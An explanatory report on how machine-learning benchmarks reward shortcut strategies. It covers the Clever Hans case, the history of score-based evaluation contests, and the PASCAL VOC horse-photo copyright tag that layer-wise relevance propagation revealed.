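# Why competitive benchmarks let flawed solution strategies go unnoticed for years

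## What is a competitive benchmark, and when is a winning strategy flawed?

In machine learning, programs learn a task from examples instead of following rules written by a person. Researchers compare these programs largely through competitive benchmarks, which fix a task, a dataset and a scoring method (the metric) and rank systems by their scores. In several well-known benchmarks, high-scoring systems were later found to depend on accidental features of the data, such as a photographer's tag in the corner of a picture or the length of a silence in a recording. Some of these flaws were discovered within months, and others only after years.

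In a benchmark for recognizing horses in photographs, the organizers collect several thousand photos, people label each one "horse" or "no horse", and a random draw divides the collection in two. The larger part is the training set, which contestants may use however they like. The smaller part is the held-out test set, which every system has to label but none may learn from. A metric turns each system's answers into a number, here the share of horse photos that it recognizes, though a real contest would also penalize false alarms. The leaderboard ranks the systems by that number. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, an essay from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, calls this whole procedure "one simple trick".

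*Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori and colleagues, 2021), a review of 107 survey papers on evaluation, distinguishes a learning problem from a task. A learning problem is a dataset plus a metric. A task is the thing people care about, such as recognizing horses, and it has no single true definition. A learning problem becomes a benchmark when researchers treat a score on it as a sign of progress on the task, but a system can do well on the learning problem and still be bad at the task.

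### Two systems with the same score

Suppose the test set holds 100 horse photos, and 40 of them carry a small tag because one photographer, who mostly photographed horses, stamped his name on his pictures. (Some horse photos in the image benchmark PASCAL VOC did carry a tag.) System A has learned what horses look like and recognizes 70% of them, with or without the tag. System B, which has learned the tag instead, recognizes all 40 tagged photos and half of the other 60.

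| System | Tagged photos recognized (of 40) | Untagged photos recognized (of 60) | Benchmark score | Score on untagged photos alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 28 | 42 | 70% | 70% |
| B | 40 | 30 | 70% | 50% |
| C | 40 | 42 | 82% | 70% |

A and B get the same benchmark score. If *t* is a system's success rate on tagged photos and *u* its rate on untagged ones, the score is 0.4*t* + 0.6*u*, so a system that scores 70% could have any *u* from 50% to 100%. Anyone who wants to use the system on photos from other sources needs to know *u*, which the leaderboard does not show.

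The held-out test set doesn't help here, because a random split puts tagged photos into the training and test sets in about the same proportion. With 40% of the horse photos tagged, the chance that 100 randomly chosen horse photos include no tagged ones is below one in a billion billion. A larger test set would only measure the same 70% more precisely.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) describes a simple network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes appeared in other positions, because it had learned the positions. Classifying by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) all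 worked on the new pictures with the original layout, so scores on those pictures could not show which rule the network was using.

An evaluator who already suspects the tag can quickly tell A from B by scoring tagged and untagged photos separately, but suspecting the tag is the hard part. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call this kind of test a stratified evaluation. They trained systems that differed only in arbitrary choices, such as the seed for the random numbers used in training, and found that systems with equal held-out scores could behave very differently on such tests. This happened in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health-record prediction, so a tie like the one between A and B is not unusual.

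System C in the table is more worrying. It adds the tag rule to system A and wins by 12 points. On untagged photos, it is exactly as good as A. A contest that rewards only the score therefore encourages the tag rule, because any team that leaves it out scores lower than it could.

Larson and Leach (2026), in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP*, report a real pair much like A and B. RVL-CDIP is a benchmark of 400,000 scanned pages, which systems sort into 16 types such as letter, invoice and resume. The pages come from lawsuits against American tobacco companies, and the parties stamped code numbers on them to keep track. Pages with neighboring numbers tend to be of the same type. A classifier given only the features of the codes is right 69% of the time, compared with about 6% for random guessing.

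Two published document-reading models, Donut and LayoutLMv3, scored 95.2% and 94.8% on the test pages. When Larson and Leach painted over the codes with white rectangles, LayoutLMv3 fell to 92.7% and Donut fell to 84.2%. To check whether the rectangles themselves made pages harder to classify, they also ran models that had never trained on the collection. All but one of these became slightly more accurate on the painted pages. The exception lost 0.6 points, all on file folders, where the code is often one of the few marks on the page. So the trained models lost accuracy because of what they had learned about the codes.

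### Clever Hans

Researchers name systems like B after a horse, Clever Hans. In 1904 Mr. von Osten, a former mathematics teacher in Berlin, was exhibiting a stallion called Hans that answered sums by tapping a hoof. Hans also gave correct answers to strangers when his owner was away, so an ordinary circus trick seemed unlikely. *Clever Hans*, by the psychologist Oskar Pfungst (1911), describes how the case was resolved and reprints the documents.

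Thirteen people signed a first report on September 12, 1904, including a circus manager, the director of the Berlin zoo and the psychologist Carl Stumpf. They had asked only whether the questioner helped the horse on purpose. Different members watched von Osten's head, eyes and hands, and nobody saw a signal. The report ruled out tricks and any familiar kind of unintentional sign, and recommended further investigation. Many readers took the report as proof that the horse could think.

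The commission had come close to the decisive experiment. In five trials, one man gave Hans a number and left, and then von Osten, who had not heard it, came in and asked the horse to calculate with it. Hans mostly tapped the number back. These failures could be excused because the first questioner had misunderstood his instructions and, in two of the trials, had told the horse to repeat the number. In its published report, the commission listed tests with a questioner who did not know the number among its precautions but omitted the results.

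Pfungst, who worked with Stumpf, ran this design properly that autumn. He showed Hans numbered cards, which the questioner could see in some trials and nobody present could see in others. He alternated the two kinds of trial so that no one could blame the failures on a tired or moody horse. Hans was right in 98% of the 42 trials in which the questioner knew the number, but in only 8% of the 49 in which the questioner did not. The results for sums were similar, with 29 of 31 correct in the first condition and 3 of 31 in the second. Tests with large blinders then showed that Hans relied on sight, since he answered 89% correctly when he could see the questioner and 6% when he could not.

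Hans was responding to tiny movements by the questioner. After setting a problem, the questioner leaned forward, and Hans began to tap. When the count reached the right number, the questioner's head jerked up, and Hans stopped. Pfungst could make these movements deliberately and get any answer he liked without asking a question. Von Osten probably never knew he was making them.

Stumpf recognized that the first investigation was meant to find out whether there were tricks, and the second to answer the question "What is the mechanism of the process?" An honest result can pass every check for fraud and still be produced in a way nobody intended. Thousands of spectators had watched Hans, but more demonstrations didn't help, because the questioner nearly always knew the answer and stood in plain view. Each success repeated the same uncontrolled test. A random held-out test set has the same weakness.

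*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) applied the horse's name to machine learning. A Clever Hans predictor is a model that scores well because of a correlation in its data that may be absent when people use the model. System B is one, even if its builders broke no rule and never noticed the tag.

### Other faults in a benchmark

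The tag is a dataset artifact, meaning that it predicts the label only because of how someone collected the photos. Benchmarks have other faults, and people often treat them all as one problem, although they distort scores differently and need different fixes.

A label error is a wrong entry in the answer key, such as a mule labeled "horse". *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) reports an average error rate of at least 3.3% across the test sets of ten popular datasets. In RVL-CDIP, where annotators went through all 400,000 pages, the rate is about 10.5% overall and 31% for the category "letter". Such errors often lower the scores of good systems. Eight leading language models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on *HLE-Verified* (2026), a corrected edition of the hard question set Humanity's Last Exam, than on the original.

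But errors that recur in the training set can have the opposite effect, because a system then earns points for copying them. Larson and Leach corrected the labels of 1,166 test pages, and LayoutLMv3 had given the old, wrong label on 76% of them. The stamped codes helped systems copy these errors. Erasing the codes lowered the image-only models' scores by 12 to 18 points on pages that did not clearly fit their label, but by only 2 to 4 points on the rest. Because one fault can make another worse in this way, there is reason to be wary of audits that look at one fault at a time.

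Leakage is information about the answers that reaches a system through the data and would not be available in real use. The simplest case is a test photo that also appears in the training set. In RVL-CDIP, 35.2% of the test pages have a duplicate or near-duplicate among the training pages. A new random split would not fix this, because the duplicates occur throughout the collection. The rate is 35.4% in a second held-out portion, which developers use for tuning. The border between leakage and artifacts is blurred, and the tobacco codes could count as either. A workable distinction is that leakage gives away the answer to a particular item, while an artifact is a pattern across many items.

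Repeated use of one test set can lead to overfitting even when the data has no defects. A team submits a system, sees its score, changes something, and keeps the change if the score goes up. Some of those gains are luck, so the leaderboard score can keep rising while true performance does not improve, as a post on Google's policy blog explains. The effect of luck can be large on a small test. If 100 independent systems would each recognize 70% of all horses in the long run, the best of them will score around 81% on a given set of 100 horse photos. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) measured the effect on 14 real benchmarks by ranking models on half of the test items and scoring the winner again on the other half. The winner's two scores differed by 2.4 percentage points on average.

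Testing on new photos from the same source would expose this last fault, because the lucky gains would vanish, but it would not expose reliance on the tag, because the same photographer's pictures would turn up again. Textbooks warn mostly about reusing test sets, yet Liao and colleagues found that even a decade of reuse had caused little or no overfitting on popular benchmarks such as ImageNet. This finding eases the concern about lucky gains but not about artifacts such as the tag.

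### When a strategy counts as flawed

A strategy is flawed if it scores well by relying on an artifact or on a loophole in the scoring, and would fail where the artifact or loophole is absent. A system can train on data containing an artifact without adopting a flawed strategy. System A, for example, saw the same tagged photos as B and still learned to recognize horses. The better evidence of a flaw comes from an intervention test, which removes or inserts the suspected cue and leaves everything else alone. Pfungst did this with his head movements, and Larson and Leach did it with white paint. A drop in score on new photos does not prove a flaw, because the new photos may be harder. Flaws are usually a matter of degree, and C's strategy is flawed to the extent of 12 points.

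A strategy that uses only part of the input is not always flawed. Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) give an example in *BenchMarker*, a toolkit for auditing multiple-choice tests. A model is given four answer options without the question: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. It might pick the soda can because it is the only drink, which is a shortcut. Or it might infer that the question was about recycling, because the other three do not degrade, and pick the soda can on that basis, which is sound reasoning. Balepur and colleagues therefore ask models to guess the missing question, and count a correct answer as a shortcut only if the guess is wrong.

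It is harder to judge whether relying on a picture's context is a flaw. Fraunhofer HHI's *How intelligent is Artificial Intelligence?* (2019), a press release on the Lapuschkin study, describes a system that had won several international image competitions partly by calling pictures with a lot of water "ship" and pictures with rails "train". The release treats this as a failure to do the task. But boats are usually on water outside the dataset too, whereas a photographer's tag is linked to the label only within it. Geirhos and colleagues note that humans also recognize objects faster in their expected surroundings, though they cope much better than networks when those surroundings are missing. They write that which rule counts as the intended one is "in the eye of the beholder".

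The working definition is of limited help here, because whether the water rule fails depends on where the system will be used. *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) argues that a benchmark for a practical task should represent the data that systems would encounter in use. By that standard, the water rule might work for years with a harbor camera, but it would miss every boat on a trailer.

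## How did evaluation campaigns come to judge systems by score alone?

Contests that rank systems by a single score took hold in American speech recognition research in the late 1980s, when funders wanted them to curb exaggerated claims. The field had a bad reputation, due in large part to John Pierce, a research executive at Bell Laboratories. In 1966 Pierce chaired a committee whose report led the US government to stop funding machine translation research. Three years later he attacked speech recognition in a letter to the *Journal of the Acoustical Society of America*.

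Liberman's *Fred Jelinek*, a 2010 obituary of a pioneer of statistical speech recognition, quotes the letter at length. Pierce objected that funders could not tell good work from bad. He compared the field's appeal to that of schemes for extracting gold from the sea, and wrote, "To sell suckers, one uses deceit and offers glamour." He also called the work "an experience, not an experiment." The typical researcher, he complained, built an elaborate system that did very little or failed in some obscure way, and nobody learned anything definite from it, so even the researchers did not find out why their systems worked or failed.

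The first objection applied to much of AI. *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (Koch and Peterson, 2024) describes how DARPA, the US defense research agency, had funded the field's leading figures since the 1960s with few conditions. According to a history that DARPA commissioned, its program managers in the 1980s lacked the expertise to assess the work. Grantees kept a "code of silence" to avoid embarrassing each other, and managers judged a project partly by how nervous the speaker looked.

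### The first contests

Jelinek's group at IBM, which started on speech recognition in 1972, ran experiments that compared algorithms on fixed training and test material, using a metric that a computer calculated. In 1985, according to Koch and Peterson, a DARPA program manager named Allen Sears proposed a competition along these lines. Teams would transcribe recordings they had never heard, and the team with the most words right would win the grant. All the teams, including the losers, would have to share their methods. The scheme became known as the common task framework, or informally as a "bake-off".

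Charles Wayne, who had come to DARPA from the National Security Agency, ran the first contest in 1987 with two entries. Carnegie Mellon University entered a system that followed hand-written rules, and the company BBN Technologies entered a hidden Markov model. This kind of model treats speech as a chain of unseen steps, each producing sounds with certain probabilities, and learns those probabilities from recordings. The statistical model's narrow win surprised most people and might have been luck. In 1988, with five more teams in the contest, it beat the rule-based system decisively.

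Linguists had dismissed such models as "dumb engineering", according to John Makhoul, who helped build BBN's entry. After years of argument, the contest settled the dispute in two rounds, which it could do because the scoring ignored how an entry worked. The metric was crude, since it also ignored a word's meaning and its importance in the sentence. Still, anyone watching in 1988 had good reason to conclude that the appeal of a system's underlying theory was a poor guide to which system would perform best.

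Histories disagree about who deserves the credit. Liberman says Wayne started DARPA's program in 1986, and traces it partly to Jelinek's efforts to share the cost of data. *AI as a Sport* (Orr and Kang, 2024) also says Wayne introduced the framework. Koch and Peterson's account is the most detailed because they interviewed program managers who had been there, but the managers were recalling events more than thirty years old.

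### What the funders got

The design dealt well with Pierce's first objection. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, prepared the data and ran the evaluations, so a team could no longer pick flattering examples or grade its own work. An official with no training in speech science could understand the result. In *Emerging trends*, a tribute to Wayne, Church (2017) calls the emphasis on evaluation "glamour-and-deceit-proof" and says no other kind of program could have won funding in America at the time.

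It also helped sustain funding. Liberman points out that a record of gradual improvement could justify a budget for decades, even without a successful product. Researchers complained at first that the constant testing made them feel they were back in kindergarten. *Datasets*, a chapter of a textbook on fairness in machine learning, quotes Church's recollection that people who had objected to two tests a year were soon testing themselves every hour.

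But a neutral referee can rule out cheating, as the first Clever Hans commission did, without learning how the answers are produced. Safeguards against deceit therefore do not protect against artifacts. In the 1985 design, only the duty to share methods addressed this problem.

### What became of the duty to share

Koch and Peterson connect the duty to disclose methods directly to Pierce. It was meant to produce the "simple, clear, sure knowledge" he had found missing. If it worked as they describe, every losing team had the means and a motive to study the winner. But the evidence for this duty is thin. In his shorter account, Liberman mentions that the teams shared data and a metric, but no obligation to disclose methods.

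By 2017 a well-known definition of the framework did not include this duty. Raji, Bender and colleagues, in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2020), quote the statistician David Donoho, who listed three elements: a public training set with labels, a group of competitors with a common task, and a referee who scores their entries on hidden test data. A contest can meet this definition even if no competitor explains anything. The histories do not trace the duty from one campaign to the next, so what happened to it has to be inferred from how later contests worked.

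In 1992, DARPA and NIST set up the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a yearly text-search competition and workshop series where teams could ask each other what they had done. The field had used shared tasks before DARPA became involved; *A survey of 25 years of evaluation* (Church and Hestness, 2019) dates them to the 1960s. A related series, in which systems extracted facts from military messages about ships, did not focus on particular metrics in its first round but settled on a common set in its second.

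Computer vision relied even more on scores alone. MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, became one of the most famous benchmarks in machine learning. Yann LeCun, one of its creators, kept an informal leaderboard on his personal website. A snapshot from February 1999 lists only each method's name and error rate, with rates ranging from 12% down to 0.7%.

MNIST's creators also changed what the test measured. In the original NIST data, the training digits came from Census Bureau employees and the test digits from high school students. The creators mixed the two groups and split them again, which made the training and test sets more alike. People usually want that from a test set, but it meant that systems were no longer tested on a kind of writer missing from their training data. A system that relied on some habit in the employees' handwriting would have scored lower on the original test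 than on MNIST.

Academic conferences then began holding competitions without DARPA or NIST. Companies sponsored some of them, including the KDD Cup, a well-known contest at a data-mining conference. Corporate prizes did not automatically carry the duty that had come with government grants, and each organizer could decide what to ask of contestants.

The Netflix Prize was the most famous of the corporate contests. In October 2006 Netflix, then a DVD rental service, offered $1 million to any team that could predict its customers' movie ratings 10% more accurately than its own software. It released about 100 million ratings and withheld about three million. Half of the withheld ratings were used for a public leaderboard and the other half to decide the winner, so a team could not win just by tuning its system to the leaderboard. *Datasets* counts 44,014 submissions from 5,169 teams. Orr and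 Kang put the number of teams at about 40,000, which probably includes many that signed up without submitting anything.

Contestants for the Netflix Prize did share methods. One, under the pseudonym Simon Funk, explained online how he used matrix factorization. This technique describes each customer and each movie by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. Other researchers had proposed it for movie recommendations in 1998, but the leaderboard showed how well it worked. The rules also required a winner to describe its method publicly.

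The winning entry, in 2009, used a neural network to combine 104 algorithms. Netflix never deployed it, because its engineers judged that the extra accuracy did not justify the work. By then the company was also streaming movies, and could learn more from what people watched than from their star ratings. The winner did predict ratings better, so its strategy was not flawed in this report's sense, but its score did not reflect the cost of running it or whether Netflix still needed predicted ratings.

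Kaggle, which started in 2010 and now belongs to Google, made the format a routine service. Orr and Kang describe one of its contests, to distinguish student essays from machine-written ones, which had drawn more than 38,900 entries from 2,516 teams by December 2023. Kaggle, too, picks the final winner on a second secret test set, which guards against gains from luck but not against artifacts.

Some recent leaderboards for language models reveal much less than a contest in which every entrant had to explain its methods. Outsiders do not even know how many versions a company tried. Singh and colleagues reported in 2025 that undisclosed private testing had benefited a handful of providers.

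Church and Hestness credit the field with considerable progress in sharing code and data, and in 2024 Donoho named shared code, along with shared data and competition, as a source of rapid progress. But disclosure reveals different things than it did in 1987. Sharing a rule-based system reveals its rules, so a reader can object to a silly one. The code for a learning system describes how it learns, and that code looks the same whether the system learns to recognize horses or the photographer's tag. Other researchers can rerun the program and get the same high score without finding out what produced it.

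### How accuracy pushed out other values

Koch and Peterson make the broadest claim about this history. They argue that benchmarks raised predictive accuracy above the other qualities scientists look for in a method, such as explainability, simplicity and efficient use of data. They conducted 45 in-depth interviews with people from universities, companies and government, read archives and old conference papers, and analyzed about 90,000 papers published from 1993 to 2018 in 14 leading AI venues.

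One of their examples is how papers present results. Early machine learning papers often contained a learning curve, a graph of accuracy against the number of training examples. It showed whether a method needed a hundred examples or a hundred thousand, which gave researchers a reason to build methods that learned from little data. Results tables have largely replaced these graphs. A typical table lists each system's accuracy, with the authors' own winning scores in bold.

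The table omits learning curves. A learning curve might have made someone suspicious, because a system that masters a supposedly hard task after very few examples may have found an easy cue. The curve would not have shown that the cue was the photographer's tag.

Koch and Peterson support this example with testimony and illustration; they did not count learning curves. They searched the titles, abstracts and topic labels of the 90,000 papers for terms related to five approaches to AI, and estimated how often papers on each approach appeared over time. Work on neural networks rose sharply in 2013, the year after a neural network won the ImageNet image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Work on the other approaches stayed roughly level, so its share of the growing field shrank. These estimates measure which methods researchers wrote about, but not what reviewers valued or whether anyone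 examined how a winning system worked.

Benchmarks had been gaining influence since the late 1980s, yet several families of methods flourished through the 1990s and 2000s, including decision trees, whose reasoning a person can follow step by step. Koch and Peterson explain that reviewers and theorists still cared about other qualities, and that computers and datasets were too small for any one family to pull far ahead. On this reading, benchmarks drove out explainable methods only when large neural networks began to outscore them by wide margins. Even then, they say, a top score was necessary but not sufficient for acceptance at the major conferences. "By score alone" therefore accurately describes how contests ranked systems, but somewhat exaggerates the role of scores in decisions to publish.

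Church and Hestness put it more strongly. In the early 1990s, they recall, a paper with an evaluation section was unusual, and ten years later a paper without one was. They worry that publication now depends on numbers and little else, and that authors no longer need to discuss how their systems work. This too is testimony, but Church is a good witness because he campaigned for evaluation when it was unpopular. He and his allies had wanted only "a seat at the table", he wrote in 2011, but they succeeded so well that evaluation left little room for anything else. In his tribute to Wayne, Church adds that Wayne did much more than run competitions, but so subtly that people might not notice until it was gone. Some of the early scrutiny may have come from an attentive program manager, so later organizers could copy the contest format without reproducing that scrutiny.

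Orr and Kang begin their account two decades before DARPA's contests, with researchers who wanted a common test for their own reasons. In the early 1960s, W. H. Highleyman and a colleague at Bell Laboratories had 50 people write out the alphabet and the ten digits, and put the 1,800 characters on punch cards. A method whose inventors had reported 78.4% accuracy on their own data scored 19.6% on these. Other laboratories asked for copies, and Highleyman offered to mail the cards for the cost of reproduction and shipping. He warned in print from the start that a proper standard should be "certainly more complete than this data of mine". The laboratories used his data anyway because it was available and everyone else had it.

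Orr and Kang chose the Highleyman data, the DARPA framework and the Netflix Prize as striking moments, and acknowledge that other cases matter too. Their genealogy shows how a convenient dataset can become a standard, but not how often this happens.

More recently, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper for the machine learning conference ICML, accept that benchmarks have been extremely effective at improving what systems can do, but they are concerned about research whose value does not show up in a score. A referee can mark an answer about whether a picture contains a bird because that is a matter of fact, but whether a system is interpretable depends on what people decide to count as an explanation, and researchers have not agreed on that. Nobody could therefore report an accepted score for explainability, which helps explain why it in particular lost ground.

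Lotfi and colleagues' historical examples are less convincing. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, a way of producing images by training two networks against each other, did not claim to beat existing methods, and one reviewer doubted that it was strong enough. But the conference accepted it, and it became one of the most cited papers in the field. Lotfi and colleagues concede that nobody can observe the discoveries a field never made. They also take much of their history from Koch and Peterson, so their agreement with it does not independently confirm it.

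## What happened with the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC?

The tagged horse photos belong to PASCAL VOC, a yearly contest in recognizing everyday objects that ran from 2005 to 2012. VOC stands for "visual object classes", and PASCAL was the European research network that funded the contest. The organizers worked at the universities of Leeds, Leuven, Edinburgh and Oxford and at Microsoft Research. In the main competition, classification, a system had to judge whether a photo contained, say, a horse. In the detection competition, it also had to mark where the horse was.

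The tag became a standard example of a flaw that a whole field had overlooked, but years earlier the organizers had raised doubts in their own papers about what the competing systems were learning, and about the horse photos in particular.

### The 2007 contest

Everingham, Van Gool and colleagues (2010), in *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Challenge*, describe how they built the 2007 dataset. They wanted ordinary pictures that nobody had taken for research, so in January 2007 they downloaded 500,000 photos from Flickr. They searched by keyword for each of 20 classes (the words for horses included "gallop", "dressage" and "paddock"), and a program picked photos at random from the results. Annotators then met in Leeds, went through 44,269 of the pictures and kept 9,963, in which they marked every object from the 20 classes. An organizer checked each annotation. When the organizers wrote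 their paper, they knew of only one error among the 24,640 marked objects.

Contestants received 5,011 labeled photos for training and 4,952 unlabeled photos for testing. Horses appeared in 287 of the training photos and 274 of the test photos. Contestants could submit only one set of answers per method, and the organizers kept the test labels secret until the contest ended.

For each class, a system gave every test photo a score for how confident it was that the photo contained the object. The organizers sorted the photos by score, from highest to lowest, and calculated average precision (AP). At any point in the sorted list, recall is the share of all horse photos found so far, and precision is the share of photos so far that contain a horse. AP averages the precision at eleven evenly spaced levels of recall, from 0% to 100%. A perfect ranking scores 100%, and a random one scores about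 6% for horses.

Most of the 17 classification entries used a technique called a bag of visual words. The program describes many small patches of a photo by their edges and texture, matches each one to the most similar patch in a vocabulary of typical patches, and counts the matches. A classifier then learns which counts go with horses. The basic technique ignores where the patches are, so it can't determine whether a patch belongs to the horse or to the fence behind it.

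The best horse score was 77.5%, while the best scores for the other five kinds of animal (birds, cats, cows, dogs and sheep) ranged from 42.6% to 58.8%. This gap might have made someone suspicious, since there is no obvious reason a horse should be so much easier to recognize than a cow. But it was not specific evidence of a tag, because riders and show-jumping fences would also have made horses easier to recognize.

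### What the organizers noticed

In their paper, the organizers examined what the classification methods were learning. They chose five entries that worked in different ways, combined their rankings, and looked at the highest- and lowest-ranked photos. They illustrated the results for cars, cats, bicycles, chairs and people, but not for horses.

Some of the systems' mistakes were reasonable, such as classifying buses as cars and dogs as cats. But the five highest-ranked wrong photos for bicycles all showed birds on branches, perhaps because thin branches produce patches like those of tubes and spokes. For chairs, the wrong photos showed rooms where one would expect a chair, and none of the top-ranked correct photos was a close-up of a chair. The systems also wrongly detected people in photos of motorbikes, and 68.9% of the motorbike photos in the dataset did contain people.

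Everingham and colleagues then removed the photos in which the object was small. A system that recognizes chairs by their appearance should do better when the remaining chairs fill more of the picture. Scores for cars rose at first, but for most classes they stayed level or fell, and the systems were very poor at recognizing photos dominated by a chair. The organizers concluded that the methods relied substantially on context and composition, and wrote that accidental regularities in the dataset limited what the scores could reveal about object recognition. In their slides for a 2008 workshop, *The PASCAL Visual Object Classes (VOC) Dataset and Challenge*, they asked whether the classifiers were "learning Object or Scene?"

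Contestants also applied nine of the methods, trained on the 2007 photos, to the test photos from 2006. Every method did worse on the older photos, by 5.0 to 12.7 points of median AP over the ten classes shared by the two contests. The best of them reached 62.1%, whereas the best entry in 2006, trained on that year's photos, had reached 74.5%.

The organizers considered several explanations. The 2007 photos might have been too uniform, or the systems might have learned peculiarities of those photos. The 2006 entries might also have exploited peculiarities of their own dataset, part of which came from a Microsoft collection of large, well-lit, centered objects. The organizers were somewhat reassured that methods that did well on one year's photos also tended to do well on the other's. That suggests the better methods had real strengths, but it does not rule out a shared flaw, because a cue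 that helps every entry about equally leaves the ranking unchanged.

A median over ten classes also hides problems in any one of them. For the detection competition, the organizers published cross-test results for each class. A system from Chicago scored higher on the 2006 photos than on the 2007 photos in all ten classes except horses. A French system scored higher on the 2006 photos in six of eight classes, but its horse score fell from 28.9% on the 2007 photos to 18.3% on the 2006 photos. The 2006 horse photos may simply have been harder, since the best detection score for horses in the 2006 contest was only 14.0%. Still, these results fit a remark elsewhere in the same paper.

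In one sentence of their discussion of the detection results, the organizers wrote that the good scores for horses might be due to unwanted regularities, because the dataset included many horse photos "taken by a single photographer at a single gymkhana event" (a riding competition). They did not mention a tag.

Flickr listed the newest photos first, so the organizers' January search had brought in an unusual number of Christmas trees. For the 2008 contest, they added a random date to each search, which they expected would also break up clusters such as the horse event. This was a sensible way to avoid too many pictures from one day, but it would do less about a photographer who tags pictures all year round, and it did not change the photos already in the 2007 dataset.

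### How layer-wise relevance propagation works

The tag came to light through a technique called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which takes a system's score for one photo and divides it among the pixels. Lapuschkin, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Analyzing Classifiers*, adapted it to the kind of model that turned out to use the tag. If *x* is the photo, *f*(*x*) the system's score for "horse" and *R*ₚ the relevance of pixel *p*, the pixel values must add up to the score:

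*f*(*x*) = Σₚ *R*ₚ

This is the conservation formula. It does not determine how much each pixel gets, so LRP also needs a rule for dividing the score.

The rule is easiest to follow in a neural network, where units sit in layers and each unit adds up weighted signals from the layer below. If unit *i* has activity *xᵢ* and its connection to unit *j* has weight *wᵢⱼ*, then *i* contributes *zᵢⱼ* = *xᵢwᵢⱼ* to *j*. The procedure runs as follows:

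1. Run the photo through the network and record every contribution.
2. Give the output unit for "horse" a relevance equal to its score.
3. Divide each unit's relevance among the units that fed it, in proportion to their contributions. Unit *i* receives *Rⱼ* × *zᵢⱼ* / Σᵢ *zᵢⱼ* from unit *j*.
4. Add up what each lower unit receives from all the units above it.
5. Repeat the last two steps, layer by layer, down to the pixels.

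If two units contributed 8 and 2 to a score of 10, their relevances are 8 and 2. If three pixels contributed 1, 1 and 2 to the first unit, they receive relevances of 2, 2 and 4, in proportion to their contributions. If a single pixel fed the second unit, that pixel receives 2. The pixels' relevances add up to 10 because each unit's relevance is fully divided among its pixels. Coloring each pixel by its relevance produces a heat map.

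Contributions can also be negative, and a pixel with negative relevance counts as evidence against a horse. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, the sum in step 3 is close to zero and the shares become very large. One common version of the rule therefore adds a small constant to the sum, so relevance is only approximately conserved.

The model that used the tag was a Fisher vector classifier, a refinement of the bag of visual words. The classifier records how the patches in a photo differ on average from a set of typical patches, which produces a long list of numbers. It then multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score. LRP runs through these steps in reverse. It divides the score among the numbers, divides each number's share among the patches that produced it, and spreads each patch's share evenly over the pixels it covers, which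 makes the heat maps blurry.

The way this model divided pictures may have made the tag easy to learn. Lapuschkin and colleagues explain in their 2019 study that it made separate lists of numbers for the whole picture, for three strips and for four quarters. One list therefore described only the bottom-left quarter, where the tag usually was.

A heat map could be misleading, so the 2016 study tested whether the hot regions mattered to the model's score. It replaced regions of a photo with random noise, starting with the hottest, and the score fell faster than when regions were replaced in random order.

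### The tag in the corner

The 2016 study compared a Fisher vector model with a deep neural network on the 2007 test photos. These are some of the AP scores:

| Class | Fisher vector model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45% | 81.60% |
| Boat | 70.88% | 77.20% |
| Sheep | 49.58% | 74.04% |
| Bird | 45.90% | 80.77% |
| Average of 20 classes | 59.99% | 72.12% |

(The 2016 paper gives the Fisher vector average as 55.99%. This looks like a misprint, because the 20 scores it lists average 59.99%, the figure in the 2019 paper.)

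The network was far ahead on birds and sheep, but on horses it led by just over one point. Judging by these scores, the two systems recognized horses about equally well, but their heat maps were very different. In one horse photo, the network's heat was on the animal, while almost all of the Fisher vector model's heat was in the bottom-left corner, where the researchers found a small copyright tag. When they averaged the heat maps of many horse photos, the same corner was hot.

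About a fifth of the horse photos carry such a tag, according to the 2019 study. That is roughly 110 pictures, or about 1% of the dataset.

The researchers then ran intervention tests, which are stronger evidence than the heat maps. When they erased the tag from a horse photo, the Fisher vector model no longer detected the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. For the 2019 study, they also made a picture of a sports car on a green meadow. The Fisher vector model found no horse in it until they pasted the tag into the corner.

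It is unclear how much of the Fisher vector model's 80.45% average precision (AP) was due to the tag, but a rough calculation gives some idea. Suppose a system recognizes horses only by the tag, and the tag appears on a fifth of the horse photos and on no others. The system ranks those photos first and the rest at random. Its precision is 100% up to a recall of 20% and then drops sharply, so its AP is roughly 30%. That is about five times the score for random guessing, which explains why a learning system would pick up the tag. It is also far below 80%, so the Fisher vector model must have ranked most of the untagged horses highly too.

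The 2019 study describes the model as relying mainly on the tag, which fits the tagged photos it shows but is too strong for the class as a whole. When Lapuschkin and colleagues grouped the heat maps by computer, they found that the model also used riders, hurdles and other signs of equestrian sport. Measuring the tag's share of the score would require calculating AP on the untagged photos alone.

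The 2016 study also measured how much the model relied on context in general, by dividing the average relevance of pixels outside the marked object by the average relevance of those inside it. For the Fisher vector model, the ratio was 1.08 for boats, because the model relied on the water. For horses it was only 0.40, and seven other classes had higher values. A general check for reliance on context would not have singled out the horse photos, perhaps because the tag is small and many of the photos lack it.

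### Would a deep network have ignored the tag?

Lapuschkin and colleagues concluded that the neural network relied on the object itself, partly because it was a more accurate model and did not need the context. But the two systems also trained on different photos. The Fisher vector model used the 2007 training photos. The network trained first on ImageNet, a much larger collection, and then on the 2012 contest photos. It had probably never trained on the tagged horses, so it had little opportunity to learn the tag.

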